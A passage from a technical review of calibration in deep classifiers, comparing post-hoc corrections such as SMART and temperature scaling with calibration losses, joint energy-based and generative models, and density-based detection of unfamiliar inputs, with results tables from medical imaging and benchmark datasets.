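The most direct comparison between corrections and calibration losses comes from the team that developed a correction called SMART. SMART, described in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2026), gives each case its own temperature based on its margin, here the gap between the two highest logits. (This is Haolan Guo, not the Chuan Guo of the 2017 paper.) The team had found that, at similar confidence, an image transformer tended to be more underconfident on cases with a large margin.

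With two labels, the margin and the desired confidence p determine the temperature completely:

T = margin / log(p / (1 − p))

With two labels, the margin and the desired confidence determine the temperature, which is how a margin of 4 and a desired confidence of 0.90 gave 1.82 above. With more labels, they only narrow the temperature to a range. For ten labels, a margin of 4 and a desired confidence of 0.80, the temperature is between 1.1 and 2.9. SMART trains a network with 49 parameters on held-out images to choose a temperature for each margin. Like temperature scaling, it leaves the order of the labels unchanged.

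Guo and colleagues applied SMART to networks trained with six different losses. The table averages their ECE figures over two datasets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and four kinds of network.

| Training loss | ECE before correction (%) | ECE after SMART (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.2 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 3.9 | 0.72 |
| Cross-entropy with MMCE penalty | 10.6 | 0.81 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
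| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| Focal loss, varying γ | 3.2 | 0.71 |

The choice of loss changes ECE by up to eight points before recalibration but by only 0.2 points afterward, and even that difference may be noise. For the same cross-entropy network, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues report an ECE after SMART of 1.37% in one comparison and 0.99% in another, which is a larger gap than 0.2 points. Based on these results, an engineer who has held-out data and wants only calibration on familiar images has little reason to change the loss.

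They also compared a standard network corrected with SMART against networks trained on two newer losses, on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50, SMART reached an ECE of 0.52%, against 1.35% and 3.58% for the losses. For a Vision Transformer, SMART reached 0.48%, while the losses gave 6.29% and 10.79%, both worse than the 5.62% of standard training. But they fitted SMART on held-out images and left the other networks uncorrected, so the comparison shows the value of a correction more than any fault in the losses.

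The choice of metric also helps SMART, because its small network learns by minimizing a smoothed version of ECE, and Guo and colleagues judge it mainly by ECE. When they trained it on log loss instead, its ECE on the Vision Transformer was 3.62%, hardly better than temperature scaling's 3.73%. On the ResNet-50, SMART kept much of its advantage, with 0.93% against 2.04% for temperature scaling. Their temperature scaling baseline also looks rather weak. It had an ECE of 5.6% on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50, while Mukhoti and colleagues, whose weights they used, had got 3.4% with the same method.

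Guo and colleagues go further and conclude from such results that log loss is the wrong objective for a correction. When they trained SMART on log loss for 80 rounds, log loss kept falling but ECE started to rise after round 30. The argument behind CalArena suggests a different reading. Because SMART only transforms the network's outputs, it can't improve refinement, so any fall in expected log loss must come from better calibration of the full list of probabilities. ECE can still rise because it measures only the calibration of the highest probability. If a doctor needs the probability of the second most likely diagnosis, log loss is the more useful measure.

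### Can a calibration loss get in the way of correction?

Wang, Feng and Zhang argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that lowering a network's ECE during training could make later recalibration less effective. They found that networks trained with techniques that discourage confidence were better calibrated at first but harder to improve with temperature scaling or binning. An overconfident network might therefore be the better starting point if it will be recalibrated after training.

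A loss that holds confidence down can make later recalibration less effective if it gives easy and hard cases similar logits. Suppose standard training gives one group of cases logits of 8 and another group logits of 4, and the right confidences are 0.98 and 0.88. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 gives those confidences. If a penalty pushes both groups to a logit of 3, confidence is 0.95 for both, and no temperature can separate them.

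Other experiments support this only in part. In the CIFAR-100 results of Mukhoti and colleagues, label smoothing had a slightly higher ECE than cross-entropy after temperature scaling, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but focal loss had a lower one. With SMART, label smoothing gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy in five of the eight combinations in the table above. The damage seems to depend on the loss, the dataset and the recalibration method.

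ECE can't show which approach is better, because it need not rise when a network merges easy and hard cases. A fair test recalibrates every network in the same way and then compares them on a proper score, which also reflects lost refinement. In Komisarenko and Kull's test of this kind, focal loss did better than cross-entropy on two datasets but not on CIFAR-10. The strongest remaining argument for changing the loss is that a different loss sometimes produces a network that separates cases better, which no later recalibration can do.

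### Medical scans

Calibration losses should be easier to use in segmentation, where a network labels every point of a scan and a single three-dimensional scan can contain over a hundred million points. An ordinary classifier makes one prediction per image, so a training batch may contain too few predictions to measure calibration.

In *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025) used this to add a calibration penalty for each scan. They measured average calibration error (ACE), which gives every confidence bin the same weight. ECE weights bins by how many points they contain, so in a scan it mostly reflects easy background points, while doctors care about the uncertain points along the edge of a tumour. The team compared temperature scaling with two versions of the penalty, one using hard-edged bins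 and the other overlapping soft bins, on four public datasets.

In the table, ACE is the average over individual scans. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Dataset | ACE, standard training | ACE, temperature scaling | ACE, hard bins | ACE, soft bins | Dice, standard training | Dice, soft bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
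| Heart MRI | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.871 | 0.864 |
| Abdominal CT | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.883 | 0.879 |
| Brain tumour MRI | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.102 | 0.905 | 0.888 |
| Kidney tumour CT | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.859 | 0.860 |

Temperature scaling lowered ACE about as much as the hard-binned penalty did, without changing the segmentation. The soft-binned penalty lowered ACE further on every dataset, but it significantly reduced the Dice score on three of the four. When Barfoot and colleagues pooled all the scans in a dataset before calculating ACE, temperature scaling did better than the hard-binned penalty on abdominal scans and brain tumours but clearly worse on kidney tumours.

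These comparisons probably favor the penalties, which Barfoot and colleagues designed themselves. They trained on ACE with 20 bins and then evaluated with the same measure. Neither penalty significantly changed ECE on the abdominal or kidney scans, and the main comparison doesn't include a proper score. The researchers fitted the temperature in one pass over 10 to 51 validation scans, with a small step size, so a full search might have found a better value. All the methods used the same validation scans to choose which version of the network to keep, but only temperature scaling also used them for fitting.

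Even with these reservations, the gain from soft bins is worth taking seriously, because they nearly halved the calibration error on the heart scans, while temperature scaling removed a quarter of it. A hospital that uses the probabilities to find regions for a doctor to check might accept a slightly worse outline in exchange for better calibration. A hospital that uses only the outline would be better off with temperature scaling or no correction.

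### Training the correction together with the network

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, try to combine the two approaches. They argue that the usual practice of correcting a network only after training wastes an opportunity. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and some may be easier to calibrate than others. Including the correction in training could influence which of these settings the network reaches.

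COG trains the network and a correction layer at the same time, on the same training images and with ordinary cross-entropy. The only change is that the correction learns more slowly. In the simplest version, the network's own final layer serves as the correction, so no extra layer is needed. On CIFAR-100, that layer's learning rate was a hundredth of the rate for the rest of the network.

Kalampalikis and colleagues describe this as a game in which the correction leads and the network follows. But both players minimize the same loss on the same data, so the weights to which training could converge are the same as in ordinary training. COG changes the path taken during training, and therefore the weights the network has when training stops. It may help simply because a slow final layer keeps the logits from growing so fast, though Kalampalikis and colleagues don't establish this.

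They tested COG with a 101-layer ResNet, and sensibly put accuracy and proper scores ahead of ECE.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.5 | 0.64 | 65.0 | 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling afterwards | 90.5 | 0.38 | 65.0 | 1.78 |
| Matrix scaling afterwards | 90.7 | 0.28 | 46.4 | 19.10 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1 | 0.43 | 65.8 | 1.58 |
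| COG with a slow final layer | 89.9 | 0.38 | 70.5 | 1.08 |

COG is far ahead on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it only matches temperature scaling, and matrix scaling beats both. On a dataset of house numbers, COG and matrix scaling tie at a log loss of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for temperature scaling.

Matrix scaling had far fewer images per parameter on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which explains the reversal. Kalampalikis and colleagues held out 20% of the training images on CIFAR-10 but only 5% on CIFAR-100, so matrix scaling had 10,000 images for its 110 parameters on CIFAR-10 and 2,500 images for 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100. Structured matrix scaling, which CalArena had found to be the best method for images with several labels, has penalties against this kind of overfitting, but Kalampalikis and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

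COG's lead on CIFAR-100 may also be partly due to tuning. Every method had the same data split, and COG also used the validation images, to choose learning rates and decide which version of the network to keep. But Kalampalikis and colleagues tuned COG's learning rates on each dataset, while the standard network had a fixed rate. The gain of more than five points in accuracy suggests that training with COG produced a better classifier, for whatever reason, and not just better probabilities for the same one.

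Their temperature scaling looks weak as well. It left an ECE of about 19% on CIFAR-100, while Mukhoti and colleagues and the SMART team got below 6% with other networks. In another test, with 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, such as whether the person has big lips, temperature scaling slightly raised the average log loss, from 0.23 to 0.24. A well-fitted temperature should rarely raise the loss on familiar data, since T = 1 would leave it unchanged. COG reached 0.21 in this test, with the convenience of not needing 40 separate corrections.

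COG's advantage did not carry over reliably to altered images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network, and its Brier score was 0.50, compared with 0.41 with temperature scaling. However, it beat temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs and rotated house numbers. Matrix scaling, fitted on a large set of only clean images, gave the best overall results on corrupted CIFAR-10 and rotated house numbers.

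## The case for modelling the inputs as well as the labels

Neither recalibration nor a calibration loss enables a network to detect inputs unlike its training data, such as a photograph of a cat given to a chest X-ray classifier. The wide reading of "represent the data distribution" is that a network should learn the joint distribution p(x, y). The network could then be used to estimate both how likely each label is and how common such inputs are. A hospital could rely on the label probabilities for ordinary scans and send unusual scans to a doctor.

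Many supporters also expect modelling the inputs to improve the label probabilities. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) note in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that researchers have hoped for decades to use models of the inputs to improve calibration and learning from unlabelled data. They complain that most work on deep generative models had focused instead on the quality of generated images.

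### The joint loss

Training on the joint distribution means minimizing, for each training case,

−log p(x, y) = −log p(y|x) − log p(x)

The term −log p(y|x) is ordinary cross-entropy, which trains the label probabilities. The term −log p(x) doesn't involve the label, and falls when the model gives the training inputs a higher density (probability per unit of input space). Because total probability must be one, the model can raise the density around chest X-rays only by lowering it elsewhere. In principle, a cat photograph therefore gets a low density even if nobody thought of cats during training. This is an advantage over Hein and colleagues' penalty for confidence on noise images.

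The input term can improve calibration only through weights it shares with the label term. If separate networks computed p(y|x) and p(x), each term would train only its own network, and the label probabilities would be the same as in ordinary training. Sharing should help most when labels are scarce. For example, a hospital with 500 diagnosed scans and 50,000 undiagnosed ones can use all 50,500 for the input term. With unlimited labelled data and a flexible enough network, sharing would change nothing, because cross-entropy alone leads to the true p(y|x).

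### Rereading a classifier's logits

Grathwohl and colleagues get a model of the inputs from an ordinary classifier without adding any parts to it. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the label probabilities unchanged. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) uses this spare freedom to represent density. If z_k(x) is the logit for label k, they define

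p(x, y = k) = exp(z_k(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities of all inputs and labels add up to one. Summing over the labels gives

p(x) = (exp(z_1(x)) + … + exp(z_K(x))) / Z

Dividing the first formula by the second cancels Z and gives back the usual softmax for p(y|x).

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logits of 12, 11 and 10 both give label probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. But the sum of the exponentials is about 11 for the first input and 245,000 for the second. Under JEM, p(x) is proportional to this sum, so the second input is about 22,000 times as likely. Ordinary training doesn't control the overall level of the logits, so a standard classifier's p(x) means little unless p(x) is trained too.

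The difficulty is Z, which is a sum over every possible input. There are 256^3072 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits. JEM avoids computing Z. Write s(x) for the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, so that log p(x) = s(x) − log Z. Then

gradient of log p(x) = gradient of s(x) − average gradient of s over inputs drawn from the model

Training therefore raises s on real inputs and lowers it on inputs to which the model gives high probability. Suppose only three inputs, A, B and C, are possible, and the model gives each a probability of 1/3. If the data contain A half the time, B half the time and C never, training pushes s(A) and s(B) up with a strength of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each and pushes s(C) down with a strength of 1/3. The pushes stop when the model's probabilities match the data.

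With images, the program has to produce samples from the model. A training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of real images and computes their cross-entropy.
2. It starts a batch of artificial images, usually from ones it stored in earlier steps and 5% of the time from random noise.
3. It alters the pixels of each artificial image 20 times, moving each time in the direction that raises s and adding a little noise.
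4. It adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, raise s on the real images and lower s on the artificial ones. It then stores the artificial images for later.

Each of the 20 alterations takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, so training JEM takes roughly 20 times as much. Grathwohl and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one graphics processor to train each model. They say in their abstract that the method adds little overhead, but later in the paper they say that training such models at this scale is orders of magnitude slower than training a classifier.

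Training also regularly broke down, and the researchers had to restart it from a saved copy, lower the learning rate or double the number of alterations. Since nobody can compute Z, it is hard even to check whether the model is learning p(x). The researchers could look at the generated images, but this check would not work for a hospital's blood-test records.

### What joint training does to calibration

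On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of images correctly. The same network with ordinary training reached 93.6%, or 95.8% with the batch normalization that Grathwohl and colleagues had removed. On CIFAR-100, JEM reached 72.2% and the ordinary network 74.2%. The ordinary network was highly overconfident on CIFAR-100, while Grathwohl and colleagues describe JEM as nearly perfectly calibrated, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE).

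Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, report an ECE on CIFAR-10 of 5.5% for an ordinary classifier, 4.2% for JEM and 2.0% for their improved version of JEM. The original JEM thus reduced ECE only modestly on this dataset.

Neither comparison rebuts the case for recalibration, because the ordinary networks were not recalibrated. Temperature scaling had already removed most of another network's ECE on CIFAR-100 with almost no extra computation. Grathwohl and colleagues reply that JEM needs no held-out data for recalibration. This is an advantage, but a small one, because fitting a single temperature takes few held-out examples.

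When trained on only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, JEM was right 74.9% of the time and the ordinary network 78.0%. Adding the remaining images without labels noticeably improved JEM's calibration but not its accuracy.

Later versions have reduced JEM's problems without removing them. *JEM++* (Yang and Ji, 2021) starts the artificial images from a rough estimate of the data distribution instead of pure noise, and limits how far each alteration can go. The 2022 version, by Yang and colleagues, adds sharpness-aware training, which favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It reached 96.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost level with an ordinary classifier's 96.2%, but sharpness-aware training alone raised the ordinary classifier to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the 2022 version reached 77.3%, against 83.4% for the ordinary classifier with sharpness-aware training. Yang and colleagues didn't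 include that classifier in their test of ECE, so it is unclear how much of their improvement in calibration came from modelling the inputs.

Research on the sampling problem continues, for instance in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026). *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) still describes sampling as a bottleneck for such models and says they generate worse images than dedicated generators do.

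Tabular data, such as records of patients' ages and blood pressures, provides a cleaner test of calibration. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) trained the same network with cross-entropy alone and with two versions of the joint loss. One version uses sampling, as in the original JEM. The other needs no sampling during training. It makes slightly altered copies of each record and trains s to be higher on the record than on the copies. They used five datasets with thousands of training records each and 24 with at most 2,000 records. The table also shows results for XGBoost, a standard method that combines decision trees and doesn't model the inputs.

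| Method | Large tables: accuracy (%) | Large tables: ECE (%) | Large tables: log loss | Small tables: accuracy (%) | Small tables: ECE (%) | Small tables: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 85.3 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 82.2 | 14.6 | 1.52 |
| Joint loss with sampling | 82.7 | 4.2 | 0.48 | 83.2 | 7.7 | 0.49 |
| Joint loss with altered copies | 85.4 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 82.9 | 12.1 | 0.86 |
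| XGBoost | 85.4 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 84.0 | 5.6 | 0.39 |

On the small tables, the joint loss with sampling nearly halved ECE and cut log loss by two thirds. On the large tables it made both worse, and the version with altered copies had little effect. This fits the expectation that shared weights help most when labels are scarce. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) likewise found the largest gains in accuracy and calibration on harder problems and with scarce data.

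However, the input term may have helped only by limiting overfitting. The network trained with cross-entropy alone had a log loss of 1.52 on the small tables, far worse than the 0.83 from always predicting the base rates, so it must have been extremely overconfident. d'Hondt and colleagues acknowledge that they took few or no measures against overfitting, such as stopping early or penalizing large weights. Those measures, or a fitted temperature, would probably have achieved much of the improvement with less computation. XGBoost had a lower ECE than either joint loss on both groups of tables.

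### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, p(x|y), and then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose X-rays like a given one are nine times as common among pneumonia patients as among healthy people, and 5% of patients have pneumonia. If healthy is the only other possibility, the probability of pneumonia is

(0.05 × 9) / (0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.32

If pneumonia becomes more common and 20% of patients have it, the hospital can replace 0.05 with 0.20, and the answer becomes 0.69.

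In *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*, Patrone and Kearsley (2025) call the distinction between these classifiers and ordinary ones superficial, because Bayes' rule ties p(y|x) to p(x|y) whether or not engineers model p(x|y) explicitly. An ordinary classifier that outputs 0.32 at a base rate of 5% implies the same factor of nine, and a hospital can adjust its output for a new base rate in the same way. But the output gives only the ratio of the two densities. If the X-ray were a million times rarer in both groups, the ratio would still be nine and the output still 0.32. A hospital needs the densities themselves to know how unusual the X-ray is.

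Some generative classifiers can compute p(x, y) exactly. A probabilistic circuit builds it from sums and products of simple distributions. In experiments by d'Hondt and colleagues, a circuit had an ECE of 1.3% on the large tables, compared with 1.9% for the network trained with cross-entropy alone. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 84.7%. On the small tables, its ECE was 7.8% and its accuracy only 78.4%. Learning the joint distribution can give well-calibrated predictions, but the circuit needed plenty of data.

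Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, can also act as classifiers. During training, the program adds noise to an input and the network learns to predict the noise. To classify a new input, the program pairs it with each possible label, adds the same noise each time and measures how well the network predicts that noise. A small error for a label means that the input is typical of that label. If L_c is the average error for label c, then

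p(y = c | x) is proportional to p(c) × exp(−L_c / T)

Suppose two equally common labels have average errors of 0.46 and 0.50. The label with the lower error gets a probability of 0.88 with T = 0.02 and 0.98 with T = 0.01. The right value of T isn't obvious in advance, because the error is only a rough substitute for −log p(x|c). d'Hondt and colleagues fitted T on validation data, so their diffusion classifiers include a form of temperature scaling.

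That correction may explain much of their good calibration. On the small tables, the two diffusion classifiers had an ECE of about 6%, close to XGBoost's, even though one of them was right only 79.7% of the time. Uncorrected diffusion scores can be very misleading. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports typical ECE values of 40% to 70% for the raw scores of a diffusion language model used as a classifier.

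A more serious problem is that a better model of the data can be a worse classifier. On the large tables, d'Hondt and colleagues trained one diffusion model, TabDiff, for between 500 and 8,000 passes through the data. With longer training, its score for generating realistic records rose from 0.32 to 0.90, where 1 means as good as real data. But its score for predicting labels fell from 0.34 to 0.25, where 0 means no better than the base rates and 1 is perfect. On the small tables, longer training improved both scores.

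A model with limited capacity may fit the inputs at the expense of the label, because the joint loss adds −log p(x) to the label's cross-entropy, and −log p(x) can be much larger. For a record with many columns, −log p(x) might be 100, while an even guess between two labels adds only 0.69. If a change to the model lowers −log p(x) by 1 but also lowers the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the cross-entropy rises by 0.59 and the joint loss still falls by 0.41.

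JEM reduces this risk by training p(y|x) directly with cross-entropy. When Grathwohl and colleagues instead trained their network on p(x|y) and p(y), its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 30.1%. Both versions describe the same p(x, y), but training could only approximate the densities, and in the second version the errors carried over to the predicted labels.

### Confidence far from the data

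Even a perfect model of p(x, y) can be very confident about the label of an input unlike anything it has seen. Take a single measurement x and two equally common classes. In the left class x is normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1, and in the right class with mean +1 and variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the right class are

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x)

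The density of the input is the average of the two normal curves.

| x | Probability of the right class | Density p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.027 |
| 10 | above 0.99999999 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

At x = 10 the model is almost certain of the label, although such inputs practically never occur. This confidence is justified if the input came from one of the two classes. But the input is much more likely to come from a broken instrument or a third class that isn't in the model, and p(y|x) assigns probability only to the original two.

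Only p(x) provides the warning, and someone has to check it. A hospital could, for instance, send a case to a doctor whenever its density is lower than that of 99.9% of the training data. In this example, the doctor would review every x above about 4.1 or below about −4.1, including x = 10. A system trained on the joint loss would give no warning if it showed its users only label probabilities.

The near-certainty at x = 10 also depends on assuming that the classes have normal tails, which data can hardly test. Cauchy distributions have much longer tails, and if both classes followed them with the same centres and a scale of 1, the probability of the right class at x = 10 would be only 0.60. A distribution could match the normal curves up to x = 6 and have long tails beyond, and a sample of a million cases would probably not reveal the difference. Patrone and Kearsley compare classifying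 a point outside the region the classes cover to dividing zero by zero. There, p(x|y) is practically zero for every class, and the ratio depends on how the model extends the curves.

Label probabilities may be enough for deciding which familiar cases to hand over. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared methods for estimating uncertainty on ImageNet. A single ordinary network was highly competitive with more elaborate methods when systems could withhold some predictions, but several of those methods were clearly better at recognizing when a photograph was unrelated to the training data.

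### Distance and density in a network's features

Label probabilities and input densities can come from separate models. d'Hondt and colleagues compared joint models with pairs of separate models, one for predicting labels and one for generating records, using the same total compute. On the large tables, the best pair was at least as good as the best joint model at every level of compute. On the small tables, a joint model did better than the best pair only at medium levels. They point out that a joint model often came close to the best pair and saves the work of maintaining two models.

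For images, many researchers model features, the numbers in a network's last layers before the logits, rather than pixels, because a few hundred features are much easier to model than thousands of pixels. But a classifier only needs features that separate its own classes, so it may give a cat photograph the same features as a pneumonia X-ray. Researchers call this failure feature collapse, and when it happens, no density computed from the features can distinguish the two images.

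Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from 2020, changes the training loss. Each class has a centre in feature space, and the score for a class shrinks with the distance d from its centre:

score = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

where σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, an input at a distance of 1 scores 0.61, and one at a distance of 3 scores 0.01. The scores don't have to sum to one, so an input far from every centre gets a low score for every class. Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question with its own cross-entropy. An extra penalty keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input, which counteracts feature collapse. DUQ measures distance, though, and neither its scores nor its loss represent p(x).

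Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), from 2021, keeps ordinary cross-entropy and counteracts feature collapse by adding spectral normalization to the network, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. After training, DDU computes the features of all the training images and fits a normal distribution to each class. The sum of these distributions, weighted by class size, gives a density for any new input. The label probabilities still come from the softmax.

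DDU weakens the claim that networks need a new objective. It provides both a label probability and a measure of how familiar an input is, and it gets the second by fitting a density to the features of a trained network. Supporters of the joint loss can answer that a density over features misses any information about the inputs that the features leave out.

"Density estimation" can also mean estimating the distribution of outcomes given a model's forecast, as in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2022). This is a form of recalibration, and it doesn't show whether an input is unusual.

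### Deterministic methods on heart scans

*Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* tested several methods from this family on two tasks using MRI scans of the heart. The first was to detect image faults in scans from 910 patients, about 91 of whom were in the test set. The second was to classify scans as normal or as showing one of four heart conditions, with 100 patients for training and 50 for testing.

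The researchers tested a version of DDU and also latent discriminant deterministic uncertainty (LDU), which compares each scan's features with a set of learned prototypes and adds three terms to the cross-entropy loss. The table shows averages over ten training runs, except for the second row, which combines the ten standard networks into one prediction. Accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies.

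| Method | Image faults: accuracy (%) | Image faults: ECE | Diagnosis: accuracy (%) | Diagnosis: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 65 | 0.31 | 74 | 0.18 |
| Ten standard networks combined | 69 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.15 |
| Standard network with MMCE penalty | 70 | 0.25 | 80 | 0.13 |
| DDU | 73 | 0.23 | 76 | 0.13 |
| LDU | 72 | 0.14 | 75 | 0.12 |
| LDU with MMCE penalty | 75 | 0.11 | 81 | 0.13 |

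LDU more than halved the calibration error for image faults and reduced it by a third for diagnosis, with no loss of accuracy. But an ECE of 0.11 to 0.14 is still too high for a doctor to rely on the probabilities as stated. With so few test patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE well above zero, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. The researchers left out temperature scaling, arguing that such corrections work poorly when the data change.

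The study gives little support for modelling the inputs, despite the names of the methods. The researchers' version of DDU adds spectral normalization but takes its confidence from the softmax, without fitting a density to the features. Its improvement must therefore come from the changed design and its settings. The researchers also used test scans from the same sources as the training scans, and they leave data from other sources to future work. A test of modelling the inputs would fit the density and check whether it flags scans that come from an unfamiliar machine or show a disease outside the five categories.

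## Whether a model of the inputs recognises unfamiliar cases

A hospital that models p(x) hopes to detect scans unlike those its network was trained on. This matters because a network calibrated on familiar data often becomes miscalibrated when the data change. In the earlier example, a temperature of 1.82 gave a confidence of 0.90 to predictions with a logit of 4, of which 90% were right. Suppose a new scanner lowers the accuracy of these predictions to 70% but leaves the logits unchanged. Confidence stays at 0.90, 20 points too high. The right temperature would be 4.7, but the hospital can't know this without labelled scans from the new machine.

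### How calibration decays when the data change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured this decay in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They altered the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. For a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, they replaced some of the input values with random ones.

The table shows the median and upper quartile of expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered versions of each dataset. Dropout here means averaging many predictions from one network, with a random set of its units switched off for each.

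| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ad clicks: median | Ad clicks: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ten networks averaged | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

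Temperature scaling still helped on altered photographs, but much less on the badly altered ones. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse than no correction. The most reliable method on photographs was a deep ensemble, which here averaged the predictions of ten networks. Networks that start from different random weights tend to give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so averaging them lowers the confidence. If three of five networks give pneumonia a probability of 0.99 and the other two give it 0.01, the average is about 0.60. Five networks gave most of the benefit, and doubling the width of a single network didn't reproduce it.

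New training losses have not solved the problem either, as Karandikar and colleagues' results on paintings and cartoons showed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call deep ensembles the gold standard, seven years after the study by Ovadia and colleagues.

All the methods in the table estimate only p(y|x). Ovadia and colleagues left out models of the joint distribution because they thought a fair comparison would be difficult. Their results therefore show that ordinary classifiers lack something, but not that a model of p(x) would provide it.

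### Unfamiliar images with a higher density

The main evidence against using p(x) as a warning comes from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and found that it gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images, when it should have given them a much lower one.

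Nalisnick and colleagues report densities in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

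The difference is about one bit per value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Going by these averages, the density of a house-number image is therefore higher by a factor of about 2^3300, or 10^994. A hospital that used this model and sent only low-density inputs to a doctor would treat the house numbers as especially ordinary and not send them.

The whole distribution of densities had moved upwards, so a few outliers don't explain the result. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have prevented it. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. Glow also had it when Nalisnick and colleagues trained it on celebrity faces or ImageNet and tested it on house numbers. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

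Part of the explanation lies in how Glow computes a density. It transforms an image x, by steps that can all be undone, into a list z of the same length. Then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log (local stretching)

where p(z) is a simple normal distribution and the second term measures how much the transformation stretches space around the image. House numbers had slightly lower values of log p(z), as one would hope, but much higher values of the stretching term. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version of Glow whose stretching is the same for every image. House numbers still came out ahead, so this term can't be the whole cause.

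### Why a high density doesn't mean a familiar input

A perfect model can show the same behaviour. Take 1,000 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution. The log density of an input x is

log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − |x|²/2

where |x| is its distance from the centre. The average of |x|² is 1,000, so a typical sample has a log density about 500 below the centre's. The centre is thus about 10^217 times as dense as a typical sample, yet samples almost never fall near it.

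Samples rarely fall near the centre, where the density is highest, because that region has so little volume. A typical sample lies about 31.6 from the centre. At half that distance the density is about 10^163 times higher, but a ball with half the radius has only 1/2^1000 of the volume, or about 1/10^301. The smaller volume outweighs the higher density, and the chance that a sample falls inside the smaller ball is below one in 10^138. Almost all samples lie in a thin shell between about 29 and 34 from the centre.

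If some unfamiliar inputs have the same centre but half the spread, their average |x|² is 250, so their log density under the model is about 375 higher than that of familiar inputs. The model correctly assigns a high density to the region where they lie and a near-zero probability to data occurring there. Nalisnick and colleagues similarly attribute the gap in their image results to the location and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log density.

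Density also depends on the units and scales in which someone records the data, which probability doesn't. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue on these grounds that better density models alone can't solve the problem. Suppose a tumour's width w is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20 mm. The density is 0.05 per mm everywhere, so no width looks unusual. If the hospital records the squared width instead, the density becomes

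0.05 / (2w)

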